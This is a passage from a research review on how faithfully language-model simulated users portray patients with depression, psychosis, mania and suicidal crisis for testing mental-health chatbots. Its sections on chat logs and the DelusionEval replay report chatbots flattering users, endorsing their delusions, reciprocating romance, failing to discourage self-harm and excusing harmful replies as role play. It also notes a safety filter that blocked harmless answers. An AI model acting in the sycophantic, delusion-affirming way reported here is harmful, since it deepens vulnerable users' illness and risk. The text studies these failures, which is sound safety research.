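Anyone who plays a patient may fall back on a stereotype. *The Average Patient* tests this with data from a study of university students who completed a 20-item trauma questionnaire. In the study, 69 students had been injured, physically or psychologically, 46 were uninjured and answered honestly, and 39 were uninjured but were told to fake an injury for a tuition discount.

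Human fakers answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores, a difference that could be due to chance. Models playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often. When the prompt told them to fake, 15 of the 17 models raised both their total scores and their share of "extremely" answers, while human fakers scored no higher than injured students.

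The honest, uninjured students matched the injured students just as well (0.99) without imitating anyone, so the fakers' close match doesn't prove that people are good actors. A simpler explanation is that people's answers are uneven whatever they are trying to do, perhaps because fakers draw on their own sleep, memories and moods. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from one small study and many models scored so high that few injured students had comparable totals. Still, the gap remained when the researchers looked only at totals that most of the fakers had reached.

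### Longer profiles help only a little

A severity label is a very sparse profile, and developers of simulated users usually write more. *The Average Patient* tried several additions with seven of the models:

| What the model received | Variation, as a share of real people's | Totals in the intended band |
|---|---|---|
| Severity label only | 16% | 39% |
| Label and a biography | 23% | 47% |
| Label and a reminder that people differ | 29% | 48% |
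| A target total instead of a label | 35% | 68% |
| Five real answer sheets as examples | 48% | 83% |
| Published client intake forms (CACTUS) | 39% | no band stated |
| Published depression personas (TalkDep) | 41% | no band stated |

The TalkDep personas are at least 300 words long, and three clinical psychologists helped write them. The 400 CACTUS intake forms contain enough information for every client to answer differently, but only 43% to 68% of the models' answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for real people. Most of the extra information in a long profile evidently has no effect on the simulated symptoms.

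Larger models did not reliably produce more varied symptom patterns. Letting a model reason before answering corrected its total scores far more than its symptom patterns. With reasoning on, three models went from placing about half their total scores in the stated band to placing 87% to 99% there, but they still reported nearly every symptom. A developer who checked only total scores would wrongly conclude that reasoning had fixed the simulator.

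*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller et al., 2026) found much the same with detailed case histories. Six models played five patients from published case reports, 50 times each, and completed a questionnaire that the real patients had also answered. The models reproduced the most severe case well but exaggerated the others. The patient with the mildest case had scored 2.64 out of 6, but the models scored between 4.08 and 5.37 when playing her.

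The models exaggerated worry about weight and body shape, which was close to the maximum for every simulated patient, but scores for dietary restraint followed the case histories. Cutting a full history down to a diagnosis and a few numbers made almost no difference. The models could also play a healthy person, with scores near zero. Moderately ill patients were absent, a gap Haase and colleagues call the "missing middle".

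Three models that had seen only the simulated patients' accounts scored them equally high, so the exaggeration seems to be in the text as well as in the ticked boxes. However, the models reading the accounts may share the stereotypes of the models that wrote them. The study also did not have people play the same patients for comparison.

### Giving the simulator a real person's symptoms

The most effective remedy in *The Average Patient* is to give the model a real person's symptoms instead of asking it to invent them. The model received one person's NHANES answers as private background, then responded in its own words as a scripted interviewer asked about each PHQ-9 symptom in turn. A second model scored the transcript.

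These interviews scored 3.30 to 4.91 on the variation measure, depending on the model, compared with 0.36 to 1.01 for patients with only a severity label. That restores half to two thirds of the variation in the real answers.

The researchers then treated the interviewer and scorer together as an assessment agent, the kind of system that developers test on simulated patients. The same agent placed 42% to 61% of the patients with real profiles in the correct severity band, but only 20% to 26% of the patients with a severity label. Nearly all its errors on the labelled patients came from those meant to be less than severely depressed, who described themselves as more ill than their labels indicated.

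A bad agent is also harder to detect when patients have nearly the same symptoms. Patients with real profiles lacked about 19% of the first eight symptoms, so an agent that marked every symptom as present would be right about 81% of the time, compared with 96% to 98% for the actual agent. Patients with only a label had almost all of the symptoms, so on them both agents would appear equally accurate.

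Five graduate students scored 64 of the transcripts and found a similar difference in severity. They placed 56% of the patients with real profiles in the correct severity band, compared with 35% of the labelled ones. When a profile listed a symptom as occurring on "several days", they rated it too high in 75% of cases. Even when given the right symptoms, the model tended to describe the mild ones too strongly.

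When real answers are private, a statistical model fitted to survey data can generate new profiles. These restored about as much variation in the interviews as real answers did, but they lacked the natural grouping of symptoms such as poor sleep and tiredness. Such generators can also do better than language models at producing the answers themselves. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) audited 37 language models as survey respondents and found that a statistical generator called a copula scored higher overall than the best of them.

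### Suicidal thoughts follow severity too closely

The PHQ-9's last item, which covers thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead, is the most direct evidence here on suicidal users, though only for depression. About 42% of real people with total scores from 15 to 24 reported such thoughts. Among simulated patients, the figure was 84% to 100% with a one-line profile, 32% to 72% with the TalkDep personas, and 0% to 20% with the CACTUS intake forms. The share of simulated users who are suicidal may therefore depend mostly on the style of profile a developer chooses.

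Suicidal thoughts in the simulated patients also went from rare to very likely as severity increased. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on simulated forms to predict the last item, which covers suicidal thoughts, from the other eight. It predicted almost no suicidal thoughts for total scores below 10. For scores of 15 or more, it predicted a probability of 73% to 99%, compared with a real rate of 38.5% to 57.5%. A test built on such patients would include few people with moderate symptoms who have suicidal thoughts and few severely depressed people without them.

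In the interviews, 95% to 100% of simulated patients labelled moderately depressed or worse disclosed suicidal thoughts when asked. Research on suicidal crisis shows that real patients often deny them. Safety filters can make denial even harder to simulate. A cloud provider's filter removed Llama 3.3's answer to the suicide question in 79% of the interviews with labelled patients. In a separate check, the filter blocked even a plain "no" if the sentence repeated the question's wording.

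### What carries over to psychosis and mania

No known study compares simulated and real patients with the same total score on a psychosis or mania scale. The closest is *The threat of synthetic respondents extends to clinical mental health screening*, in which a model answered seven screening questionnaires, one of them for psychotic disorders, as 2,106 personas. Personas with the matching diagnosis scored above the clinical cut-off on five of the seven, and scores rose with the assigned severity. These results don't show whether the personas' symptom patterns resemble those of real patients, because personas with identical symptoms could all score above a cut-off.

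The information budget is a mathematical limit, so it applies to any illness, not only depression. Whether models also simulate psychosis as an average patient has to be tested, but they probably do, because simulated patients varied too little on every questionnaire that allowed the comparison. The average patient's symptoms are harder to predict. If a model treats hearing voices and believing one is being watched as typical, nearly every simulated user will have both symptoms, and few will believe that an organ is rotting. Disorganised speech could appear in all simulated users or none, whereas it affects roughly half of real patients with schizophrenia.

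Simulators could get mania wrong in a similar way. The DSM requires an elevated mood and at least three of seven other symptoms, such as racing thoughts, little need for sleep or reckless spending. Ninety-nine combinations of those symptoms meet the rule, and a simulator that always included all seven would produce only one of them.

The psychosis profiles in SIM-VAIL name specific themes and aims, so they resemble the published depression personas more than a bare severity label. Even with those personas, the patients simulated by all 17 models varied 1.6 to 4.8 times less than real people. That range is the best available guess for the psychosis profiles, but it comes from depression and from forms that ask about every symptom. A chatbot user chooses which symptoms to mention, which could hide the uniformity or increase it.

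Basing simulated users on real profiles could be tried with psychosis, since researchers already have clinicians' ratings of patients' delusions, hallucinations and disorganisation. It would probably work better for what users say than for how they say it. A model can turn "slept badly on most days" or a belief about the neighbours into a sentence, but patients show disorganisation without describing it. Given a disorganisation score of 3 out of 7, the model would have to write sentences that are disorganised to that degree, and no questionnaire measures whether it can.

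## Clinicians' judgements of realism

Developers most often defend their simulated users by having clinicians read the messages those users write. They argue that if clinicians find the messages believable, the users are realistic enough for testing a chatbot. Unlike most text and questionnaire comparisons, this evidence directly covers psychosis, mania and suicide risk.

Weilnhammer and colleagues collected clinicians' ratings of realism for SIM-VAIL. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) did the same for an early version of VERA-MH in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of simulated therapy patients with alcohol use disorder in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*. Applying their findings to psychosis or mania is therefore an inference.

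| | Weilnhammer and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues | Steenstra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated condition | Psychosis, mania and three others | Suicide risk | Alcohol use disorder |
| Raters | 27 doctors | 6 mental health clinicians, one left out of the realism results | 6 professionals, 3 graduate students |
| Material for each rating | One user message and the chatbot's reply | A conversation of up to 20 turns | A therapy session, the patient's profile and simulated thoughts |
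| Average realism (1 to 5) | 4.15 | 3.43 for presentation, 2.89 for communication style | 3.77 |
| Real transcripts mixed in | No | No | No |
| Agreement between raters on realism | No figure | No figure | No figure; apparently one rater per session |

### One message or a whole conversation

The doctors in SIM-VAIL gave the highest scores. They made 488 ratings of 375 exchanges, choosing "reads as genuine" 44% of the time, "broadly plausible" 36% and "clearly artificial" 1%. All had verified medical licences, but their experience with psychosis and mania is unclear. Of the ten who gave a specialty, six were family doctors, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthetist.

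The doctors also did not know which condition each message was supposed to portray. That kept the label from influencing them, but it means the average of 4.15 measures how closely the messages resemble those of people in general, rather than people with the intended condition. If a simulated manic user wrote like a cheerful, healthy person with a business idea, the message would deserve a 5, because a real person could easily have written it, even though it contained no sign of mania.

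The doctors rated single exchanges, though Weilnhammer and colleagues cite the ratings as evidence that the simulated conversations were broadly realistic. A simulated user that sent nearly the same believable message eight times could have scored well. A language model rated whole conversations and gave them 8.15 out of 10 for realism. But it came from the same developer as the model that simulated the users, and might not detect writing habits the two share.

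The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study read whole conversations, and their most common complaint was repetition. The developers have since given the simulated users a memory of their earlier statements, which seems to help. Repetition may partly explain why the study's realism scores were lower than SIM-VAIL's, but the two studies also differed in their raters, questions, models and conditions.

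Bentley and colleagues asked clinicians for separate realism ratings of the user's presentation as someone with mental health concerns and the user's way of communicating. This is close to the distinction between content and form. The clinicians found communication less realistic, and its scores varied more with the model playing the user. Average communication scores ranged from 2.52 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 3.21 for Gemini 3, while presentation scores ranged from 3.32 to 3.61. Each model played the user in only 30 conversations, so the ranking could change with more data.

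Both studies report how well raters agreed about the chatbot. Clinicians in the VERA-MH study agreed well on how safely the chatbot behaved (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). Doctors in SIM-VAIL agreed much less on how concerning the chatbot's replies were (0.31). Neither figure shows whether two clinicians would give the same simulated user the same realism score.

### When strange language passes for illness

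The nine raters in Steenstra and colleagues' study knew that the patients were simulated. For each of 30 sessions, a rater read the patient's profile, the dialogue, the patient's simulated thoughts and a diary of the following week. The average score of 3.77 was significantly above 3, but a 3 only means that the rater neither agreed nor disagreed with statements such as "the simulated patient felt authentic". Nobody used the form to rate a real patient's session, so there is no score for real patients to compare with 3.77.

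The item on the diary and the events of the simulated week scored highest, at 4.27. The other seven items averaged 3.70. The lowest of these, at 3.47, was on whether the patient could be mistaken for a real one.

In interviews, raters praised some simulated patients warmly, and one rater said a patient reminded them of an actual client. The most common complaint was artificial language. One rater said a patient sounded "like a dramatic Disney movie", another described a session in which the patient and chatbot got stuck arguing in metaphors, and a third objected to clinical phrases such as "functional reward".

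Some raters then found reasons to excuse this language. The one who mentioned Disney thought people might be more dramatic when they type. Another said that clients with substance-induced psychosis ramble and use metaphors, and that clients with religious delusions may quote scripture.

Those observations may well be correct, but they make realism harder to judge in psychosis than in most conditions. A reader who expects strange language from a patient may mistake a language model's faults for symptoms. For example, a simulated user who repeats an elaborate metaphor for ten messages could seem convincingly unwell, even if real patients seldom write that way.

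### Recognising a delusion is a different task

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower check on simulated users who develop delusions about a chatbot or a divine mission. Two co-authors with doctoral training in clinical psychology read messages in isolation, rated the level of distress in each, and noted whether it contained beliefs that seemed disconnected from reality. The researchers then compared these judgements with the labels used to generate the messages.

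They measured the match with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa between raters and labels was 0.57 for delusional content. If half the messages were labelled delusional, chance agreement would be 50%, and this kappa would mean that raters and labels matched about 79% of the time. For distress, weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.81.

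These results show that the messages usually had the intended content, but not that a deluded person would have written them. An invented message such as "I am severely distressed, cannot sleep, and believe that you are a conscious being" would easily pass both checks.

The raters' questions also could not reveal flaws in how the messages were written. The simulator's instructions require two to four short sentences, each with closing punctuation. A real user might send only "they know i'm home", which breaks both rules. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that their messages are stylised compared with real chat logs.

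### What a blind test adds

None of these studies shows how clinicians would have rated real messages. In a blind test, raters see real and simulated text mixed together and try to tell them apart. If they can't, they will be right about half the time.

In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026), fifty psychology students each judged ten replies written by GPT-4o and ten from resident doctors acting as patients. Both sets of replies answered the same questions from doctors, and the patients portrayed had respiratory complaints. The results therefore illustrate the method but provide little evidence of how well clinicians would recognise psychosis.

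Half the students received a short hint that computer replies tend to be more formal, avoid "um" and repeated words, and are sometimes longer.

| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Human replies judged human | 78% | 85% |
| Simulated replies judged human | 68% | 48% |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 68% |
| Chance that a reply judged human was human | 53% | 64% |
| Chance that a reply judged simulated was simulated | 59% | 77% |

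The last two rows can be calculated from the first two because half the replies were human. With the hint, for example, a reply judged human had a 0.846 ÷ (0.846 + 0.483), or 64%, chance of being human.

Without the hint, students judged 68% of the simulated replies to be human, compared with 78% of real people's replies. On its own, the 68% would overstate the simulator's success, because the students tended to call everything human. The hint widened the gap from 10 percentage points to 36 although the replies did not change, so realism judgements evidently depend on what raters know to look for.

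No known blind test uses real messages from people in psychosis, mania or suicidal crisis. Researchers who ran one could tell clinicians about measured differences between simulated and human text, such as that simulated users often write too much, hesitate too little and become hopeful too soon. If clinicians still could not tell the messages apart, that would be much stronger evidence of realism than an average rating of 4.15 without a comparison.

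### Believable messages and a believable group

High realism scores are evidence that a simulator is faithful only if clinicians would notice when its messages were unlike those of patients. They may not, because they know patients mostly from conversation, and probably few have read what someone types to a chatbot during a manic episode. An experienced psychiatrist could therefore recognise the symptoms and still have little idea how long the messages should be.

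Clinicians may also rate textbook cases as more realistic. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), two psychology experts interviewed two simulated versions of each of 30 psychiatric patients, one based on the raw case description and one on a more carefully constructed profile. They rated the constructed version as more authentic. It was also easier to diagnose, as their first diagnosis was the intended one in 29 of 30 interviews, compared with 24 of 30 for the other version.

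The simplest explanation is that the better profiles made the model follow each case more closely. But a patient with all the typical symptoms and no confusing ones would also be easy to diagnose and might seem authentic to an expert. Telling these explanations apart would require interviewing real patients in the same way.

*The Average Patient* found a lack of variety in symptom questionnaires, which a clinician could miss even if they judged every message perfectly. It also notes that existing benchmarks for simulated patients measure how plausible a transcript looks to a rater.

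In SIM-VAIL, a doctor rated about 16 exchanges in a session, so only about three would have come from users with psychosis. Suppose that half of all real users with psychosis write in a disorganised way, but every simulated one writes in an orderly way. Three real users would all be orderly one time in eight (0.5³ = 12.5%), so a doctor who saw three orderly messages would have no reason to object to any of them, even if told which three were meant to show psychosis.

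Bentley and colleagues' clinicians were better placed to notice whether the simulated users were too similar to one another, because they rated an average of about 45 conversations each and all 90 conversations came from only ten profiles. But the rating form covered one conversation at a time, so it had no place to record this similarity.

Researchers can check how varied simulated patients are separately from how realistic they seem. *DIPSY* (2026), a benchmark for psychiatric interviewing, has three licensed clinical psychologists rate realism and then examines whether its simulated patients express symptoms in varied ways, within and across disorders. Data from real users can also reveal faults that a reader would miss. In *PersonaForge*, a simulator of people who use AI agents for work, Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) flag simulated messages longer than 1,500 characters, because 99.2%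 of real follow-up messages were shorter.

### Faults that clinicians can catch

Defenders of clinical ratings can reply that clinicians catch faults that software misses. A simulated manic user might report barely sleeping for four days and feeling wonderful, then complain two messages later of sleeping until noon. The messages could match real ones in length, vocabulary and semantic similarity, but a clinician would see at once that the account is contradictory.

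The experts in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* flagged at least one error in 16 of the 30 interviews with patients played from raw case descriptions, but in only 4 of the 30 with patients played from constructed profiles. They also flagged fewer of the patients with constructed profiles for disclosing too much. One of Steenstra and colleagues' raters noticed that a patient who was ready to change, according to his profile, sounded hopeless throughout the session.

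Clinicians' objections may also be more informative than their approval. In the blind test, students who had the hint were right 77% of the time when they called a reply simulated, but only 64% when they called it human. This pattern has not been tested with clinicians and psychiatric patients, but it would make sense there, because one impossible detail can expose a simulated patient, whereas a believable message does not show that the rest are faithful.

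In the VERA-MH study, Bentley and colleagues asked the clinicians how much suicide risk each user showed and how openly the user disclosed it, then compared the answers with the simulator's instructions. These questions did not mention realism, but they produced the study's most useful criticism. Of the 208 risk ratings, 72% matched the instructions. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the clinician saw less risk than the instructions specified.

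Clinicians' ratings of disclosure matched the instructed level only 37% of the time, close to the one-third expected from random guessing among three levels. Users instructed to be guarded evidently did not seem clearly different from those instructed to be open. A chatbot's ability to detect risk in guarded users is one of the main things such a test should measure, but a developer could not have relied on these disclosure labels to tell which conversations tested it.

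## Chat logs from people who reported delusions or harm

Clinicians rarely see what patients type to chatbots, but some users have given researchers their conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages that 19 people exchanged with chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. Some had answered a survey about harm from chatbots, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who say chatbot use has harmed them emotionally. Journalists had already written about some of their cases.

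These were severe cases, and one participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the sample can't show how often chatbot users become delusional. They also had no official diagnoses for the participants. Some may have been psychotic or manic, and others may have held strange beliefs without either condition.

### What the users wrote about

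Moore and colleagues defined 28 codes, each for one thing a user or chatbot might do in a message. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read every message along with the three before it and scored each relevant code from 0 to 10. Scores above a cutoff counted as matches.

| What the user does | Average share of a participant's messages | Participants with at least five such messages |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses friendship or partnership with the chatbot | 21.6% | 19 |
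| Implies that the chatbot has feelings or consciousness | 20.6% | 19 |
| Raises mystical or pseudoscientific themes | 19.3% | 19 |
| States a delusion | 15.5% | 18 |
| Expresses romantic interest in the chatbot | 5.8% | 15 |
| Expresses isolation | 1.6% | 16 |
| Reports a mental health diagnosis | 1.4% | 15 |
| Expresses violent thoughts | 0.1% | 2 |
| Expresses suicidal thoughts | under 0.05% | 3 |

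Even in this group, about 85% of users' messages contained no explicit delusion. The true share may be higher, because the model flagged too many matches. Of 280 randomly chosen messages, it flagged 49, while a majority of human raters saw a match in only 25. The counts for suicidal and violent thoughts are more reliable, because two researchers read every flagged message and kept 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. But those counts include only explicit statements, so they would miss someone who only hinted at suicide.

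A simulated user who brings up a delusion in every message would therefore be unlike these people. Several of them also started with ordinary tasks. One asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another discussed physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. These cases support the earlier inference that a real person may build up to a delusion that a simulated user would present all at once.

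Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories and nine involved AI sentience. Only three involved a feeling of being watched, a theme in the SIM-VAIL psychosis profiles. Recruitment may partly explain the low number, because people who feel watched may be less willing to share their private chats with strangers.

Users' messages were also closely tied to the chatbot's behavior. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot did the same within three messages were 7.4 times higher than usual. After romantic messages, conversations also tended to continue more than twice as long. This doesn't prove that romance prolonged them, since people who are already absorbed may be more likely to express it. GPT-4o, a model known for flattering users and agreeing with them, accounted for 81% of the chats. The same people might have written differently to a more cautious chatbot,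 so a simulator that closely copied these logs could still be wrong about how users respond to newer chatbots.

### Conversations of a thousand messages

The median conversation in the logs had 14 messages, fewer than the 20 in a full SIM-VAIL test, but the average was 82 because some conversations were very long. The shorter half of the 4,761 conversations can contain at most about 33,000 messages (2,381 × 14), so more than 91% of all messages were in the longer half.

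All but one participant had at least one conversation of more than 400 messages. The median participant's longest conversation had 1,054 messages, and the longest overall had 5,067. If messages alternate, 1,054 messages make 527 exchanges, more than fifty times SIM-VAIL's limit of ten. The simulated patients in PSI-Bench stopped after 16 turns, and the SimUsers built from Reddit posts after 34.

For the 11 participants whose messages had dates, the logs covered 346 to 1,006 days. These periods include ordinary use, so they don't show how long anyone was delusional. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that some users drift towards delusions or suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. A ten-round test can represent only one moment in that process.

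### Cases seen by clinicians

Case reports include diagnoses, which the logs lack. The most useful one for mania is *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026). The patient, a man in his thirties, had slept about five hours in six nights after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. In hospital he had pressured speech, flight of ideas and fixed grandiose delusions. He gave the doctors a transcript of a conversation with ChatGPT that began after he took the drugs and continued until he was in the emergency department.

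He told ChatGPT that he would leave his job for a music career and that he had "cracked the code". But he also asked whether his experiences were real, whether its answers were correct and what mania was. A simulated manic user who never expresses doubt would not ask these questions. They matter in a harm test because each one gives the chatbot a chance to suggest that the user may be ill. ChatGPT told him that mania usually involves a loss of insight and praised him for checking in.

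Shah and Morrin quote almost only the chatbot's side of the conversation, so their report doesn't show whether the flight of ideas that doctors heard from the man also appeared in his messages.

Two other patients differed in how they spoke. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old in a first episode of psychosis who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah. He had no formal thought disorder. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl with pressured speech, grandiose delusions and fluctuating confusion, whose parents found thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months. Her messages might have looked quite different from his, but neither report includes enough text to tell.

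Searches of medical records cover more patients in less detail. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients at a medical centre in Tennessee. They found 28 whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse, including 17 in a first episode and seven with bipolar disorder. Only six of the 28 had delusions focused on AI, but all 19 people in the chat-log study implied that the chatbot had feelings or consciousness. The two measures differ, but test designers who relied on the logs alone might write too many profiles of users with delusions about sentient AI.

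A Danish team found more cases among fewer patients. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the team searched notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, and Moore and colleagues report that it found 38 for whom a chatbot may have been harmful. That is about 0.07%, five times the rate in Tennessee, but the Danish search also covered harms other than psychosis. Both searches would have missed patients whose clinicians never mentioned chatbots in the notes.

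### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT users

OpenAI can look for signs of illness in far more conversations than outside researchers can. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives the company's estimates from October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of users | Share of messages |
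|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |

The two percentages in each row also give a rough idea of how often an affected user shows these signs. If users with signs of psychosis or mania send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows such signs (0.01 ÷ 0.07). Because the percentages are rounded, that share could be anywhere from about one in fifteen to one in four. If these users send more messages than average, the share is smaller. These estimates are consistent with the chat logs, in which most messages from people with delusions did not state a delusion.

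The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that OpenAI considers its figures rough and that the categories overlap. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* also discusses how hard it is to measure such rare events. If 70 of every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds all 70 but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would flag about 170 people, more than twice the true number.

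Bergson and colleagues' estimate, 0.013% of patients, measures something different from OpenAI's figures, although they write that the two converge. Bergson and colleagues counted psychiatric patients whose notes, over more than three years, linked a chatbot to worse psychosis. OpenAI counted users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week, whether or not the chatbot had affected them, and didn't separate the two conditions. Neither figure measures how many people chatbots have harmed.

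### How replay works

Researchers can also use the logs to test other chatbots. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 conversation histories of up to 20 messages each from 18 participants and had 16 language models reply to them.

Suppose a history consists of a user message u₁, the original chatbot's reply r₁, then u₂, r₂ and so on. The tested model first receives only u₁ and writes a reply, which another model, GPT-5.1, judges. The tested model then receives u₁, r₁ and u₂, with the original chatbot's reply in place of its own, and replies again. A 20-message history usually produces about ten replies to judge.

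The judge scores each reply from 0 to 10 for a behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, and a score at or above the cutoff counts as a match. The final score is the percentage of all replies, across histories, that match. If six of ten replies match in one history and one of five in another, the final score is 7 ÷ 15, or 47%.

The histories for different behaviours overlap but are not identical. These results cover two of the 16 behaviours:

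| Who wrote the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 5.7% |

Qwen3.5-9B rarely endorsed delusions, but it also almost never discouraged self-harm. Larger, newer or reasoning models were not consistently better. A larger Qwen model often justified harmful replies in its written reasoning by treating the conversation as role play or creative writing, although the user's messages were real.

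The self-harm score counts every reply in a history where the user has expressed suicidal thoughts, including replies to later messages that may be about something else. A reply that doesn't discourage self-harm is therefore not always a mistake.

### The effect of earlier messages

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 more of the original conversation. Adding 350 earlier messages to the start of each history raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. Across behaviours, each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and reduced discouragement of harm by about the same amount. These estimates control for how often the earlier replies already contained the behaviour, so imitation of more bad examples does not fully explain the changes.

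The rise from 30.0% to 41.1% may partly reflect a change in which histories were included. The 30.0% figure came from all histories, but the longer test included only those with at least 350 earlier messages. The researchers repeated the analysis with a fixed set of histories for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but report no such check for self-harm. The self-harm result also rests on 40 histories from six people at most.

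If long conversations do weaken safeguards, a ten-round test that starts with no chat history would miss the effect, even if the simulated user's messages were perfectly realistic.

### Why the same model scored lower the second time

In the original transcripts, 86.2% of replies showed delusional behaviour, which covers mystical themes, endorsing delusions, and false claims about the chatbot's sentience or abilities. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, but when the researchers ran it on the same histories, the rate was only 50.3%.

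Much of this gap probably arises because the researchers chose histories from stretches in which the original chatbot showed a behaviour especially often. Suppose a chatbot endorses a delusion in half its replies, at random. A researcher who keeps only the stretches where it did so in at least eight of ten replies will record a rate of at least 80%. Running the unchanged chatbot again would give a rate of about 50%.

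The original conversations may also have included things that replay leaves out, such as ChatGPT's hidden instructions and its memory of other chats. If so, replay would underestimate how badly some chatbots behave in actual use.

The rerun of GPT-4o is therefore a fairer baseline for other models than the original transcripts. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6% for delusional behaviour, still far below the 50.3% for the rerun. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1% and Grok 4.20 about 70%, both worse than GPT-4o under the same conditions. Every model scored below the original transcripts, but that alone doesn't show that they are all safer than the chatbots these people used.

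### What replay cannot reproduce

In replay, the user can't react to the new reply. If GPT-5.4 gently questions a delusion at the first message, the second test still uses the message the user wrote after the original chatbot encouraged the delusion. Replay can therefore test a cautious chatbot on situations it might have prevented. It may also miss harm that builds up over a chatbot's own replies, because the researchers discard each reply before the next test.

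Replay also represents what users say better than how they say it. When choosing histories for DelusionEval, the researchers favoured those that made sense without earlier context and stayed on one topic. Their instructions gave a low cohesion score to conversations that drifted across three or more unrelated subjects. That rule is reasonable for a benchmark, but it would tend to remove flight of ideas and disorganised writing. A chatbot could therefore do well in DelusionEval without responding to anyone who is hard to follow.

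The number of participants is also small. Each contributed between 3 and 99 histories, and all the examples of romantic interest came from six people. The main comparisons between models kept the same direction when the researchers left out any one participant, so no single person caused the results. However, the results may not apply to users who would never volunteer their chats.

### Testing the logs with clinical language measures

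No published study seems to have applied clinical language measures to these logs. The codes cover what users said but don't measure semantic similarity, perplexity or how far users' replies drift from the chatbot's questions. The closest work is the DelusionScore analysis by Shimgekar and colleagues, but it used simulated users.

Simulator developers lack typed text from people who were talking to a chatbot while delusional, and such an analysis would provide it. It would probably be best to compare each person's earlier and later messages. Many of the logs cover more than a year, so researchers could check whether someone's language changed as the delusion developed. They could also use the timestamps to check whether that person began to write more, or at unusual hours, as would be expected in mania.

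Comparing each of the 19 participants with themselves would be more informative than comparing them with 19 other users, because it would remove some of the variation between individuals. That variation could hide small effects. Premananth and Espy-Wilson found only small differences between people with schizophrenia and healthy speakers, and no clear trend in semantic similarity as symptoms became more severe.

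Several things could still distort the measurements. One participant repeatedly pasted a chatbot-written passage into new conversations, so a program might attribute the chatbot's style to the user. Removing identifying details can also make normal writing look odd, which would raise perplexity for a reason unrelated to the user's health. In one DelusionEval excerpt, a user mentions going on "a Angela Crane cruise", presumably because software mistook the cruise line's name for a person's and replaced it.

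Message length would be simpler to measure, but the published figures combine users' and chatbots' messages. Messages in the DelusionEval histories average about 141 words. The chatbots probably wrote most of those words, so users' messages are probably much shorter on average.

Researchers could not attribute even a clear change in language to psychosis or mania without a clinical assessment. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford University that would compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. If the records show when a patient was psychotic or manic, researchers could check what that patient typed at the time.

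## Experiments on making simulated users more faithful

Researchers cannot yet compare chat logs with treatment records, but they can learn what a simulator lacks by changing one part of it and measuring its text again. Most of these experiments concern depression or ordinary chatbot tasks, and the one closest to psychosis did not simulate a user.

### Disorganised text from a disturbed model

In 2023, Fradkin and colleagues had GPT-2, an early model that simply continues a text, write narratives while they interfered with how it chose words. In some runs they raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word. If the model gives a candidate word w the score z(w), it picks that word with probability

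P(w) = exp(z(w) ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(z(v) ÷ T)

where T is the temperature and the sum covers every candidate word v. Suppose three words could follow "My sister has two", and at T = 1 their probabilities are 70% for "boys", 20% for "dogs" and 10% for "winters". At T = 2 the probabilities become 52%, 28% and 20%, so the oddest word comes up twice as often.

In other runs, they shortened the model's memory span, the amount of preceding text it could use. A model with a short memory span can finish a phrase sensibly even when it no longer has access to the story's subject.

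| Measure | More randomness | Shorter memory |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in meaning between neighbouring sentences | Rose | Rose |
| Distance in meaning between words | Rose | Fell |
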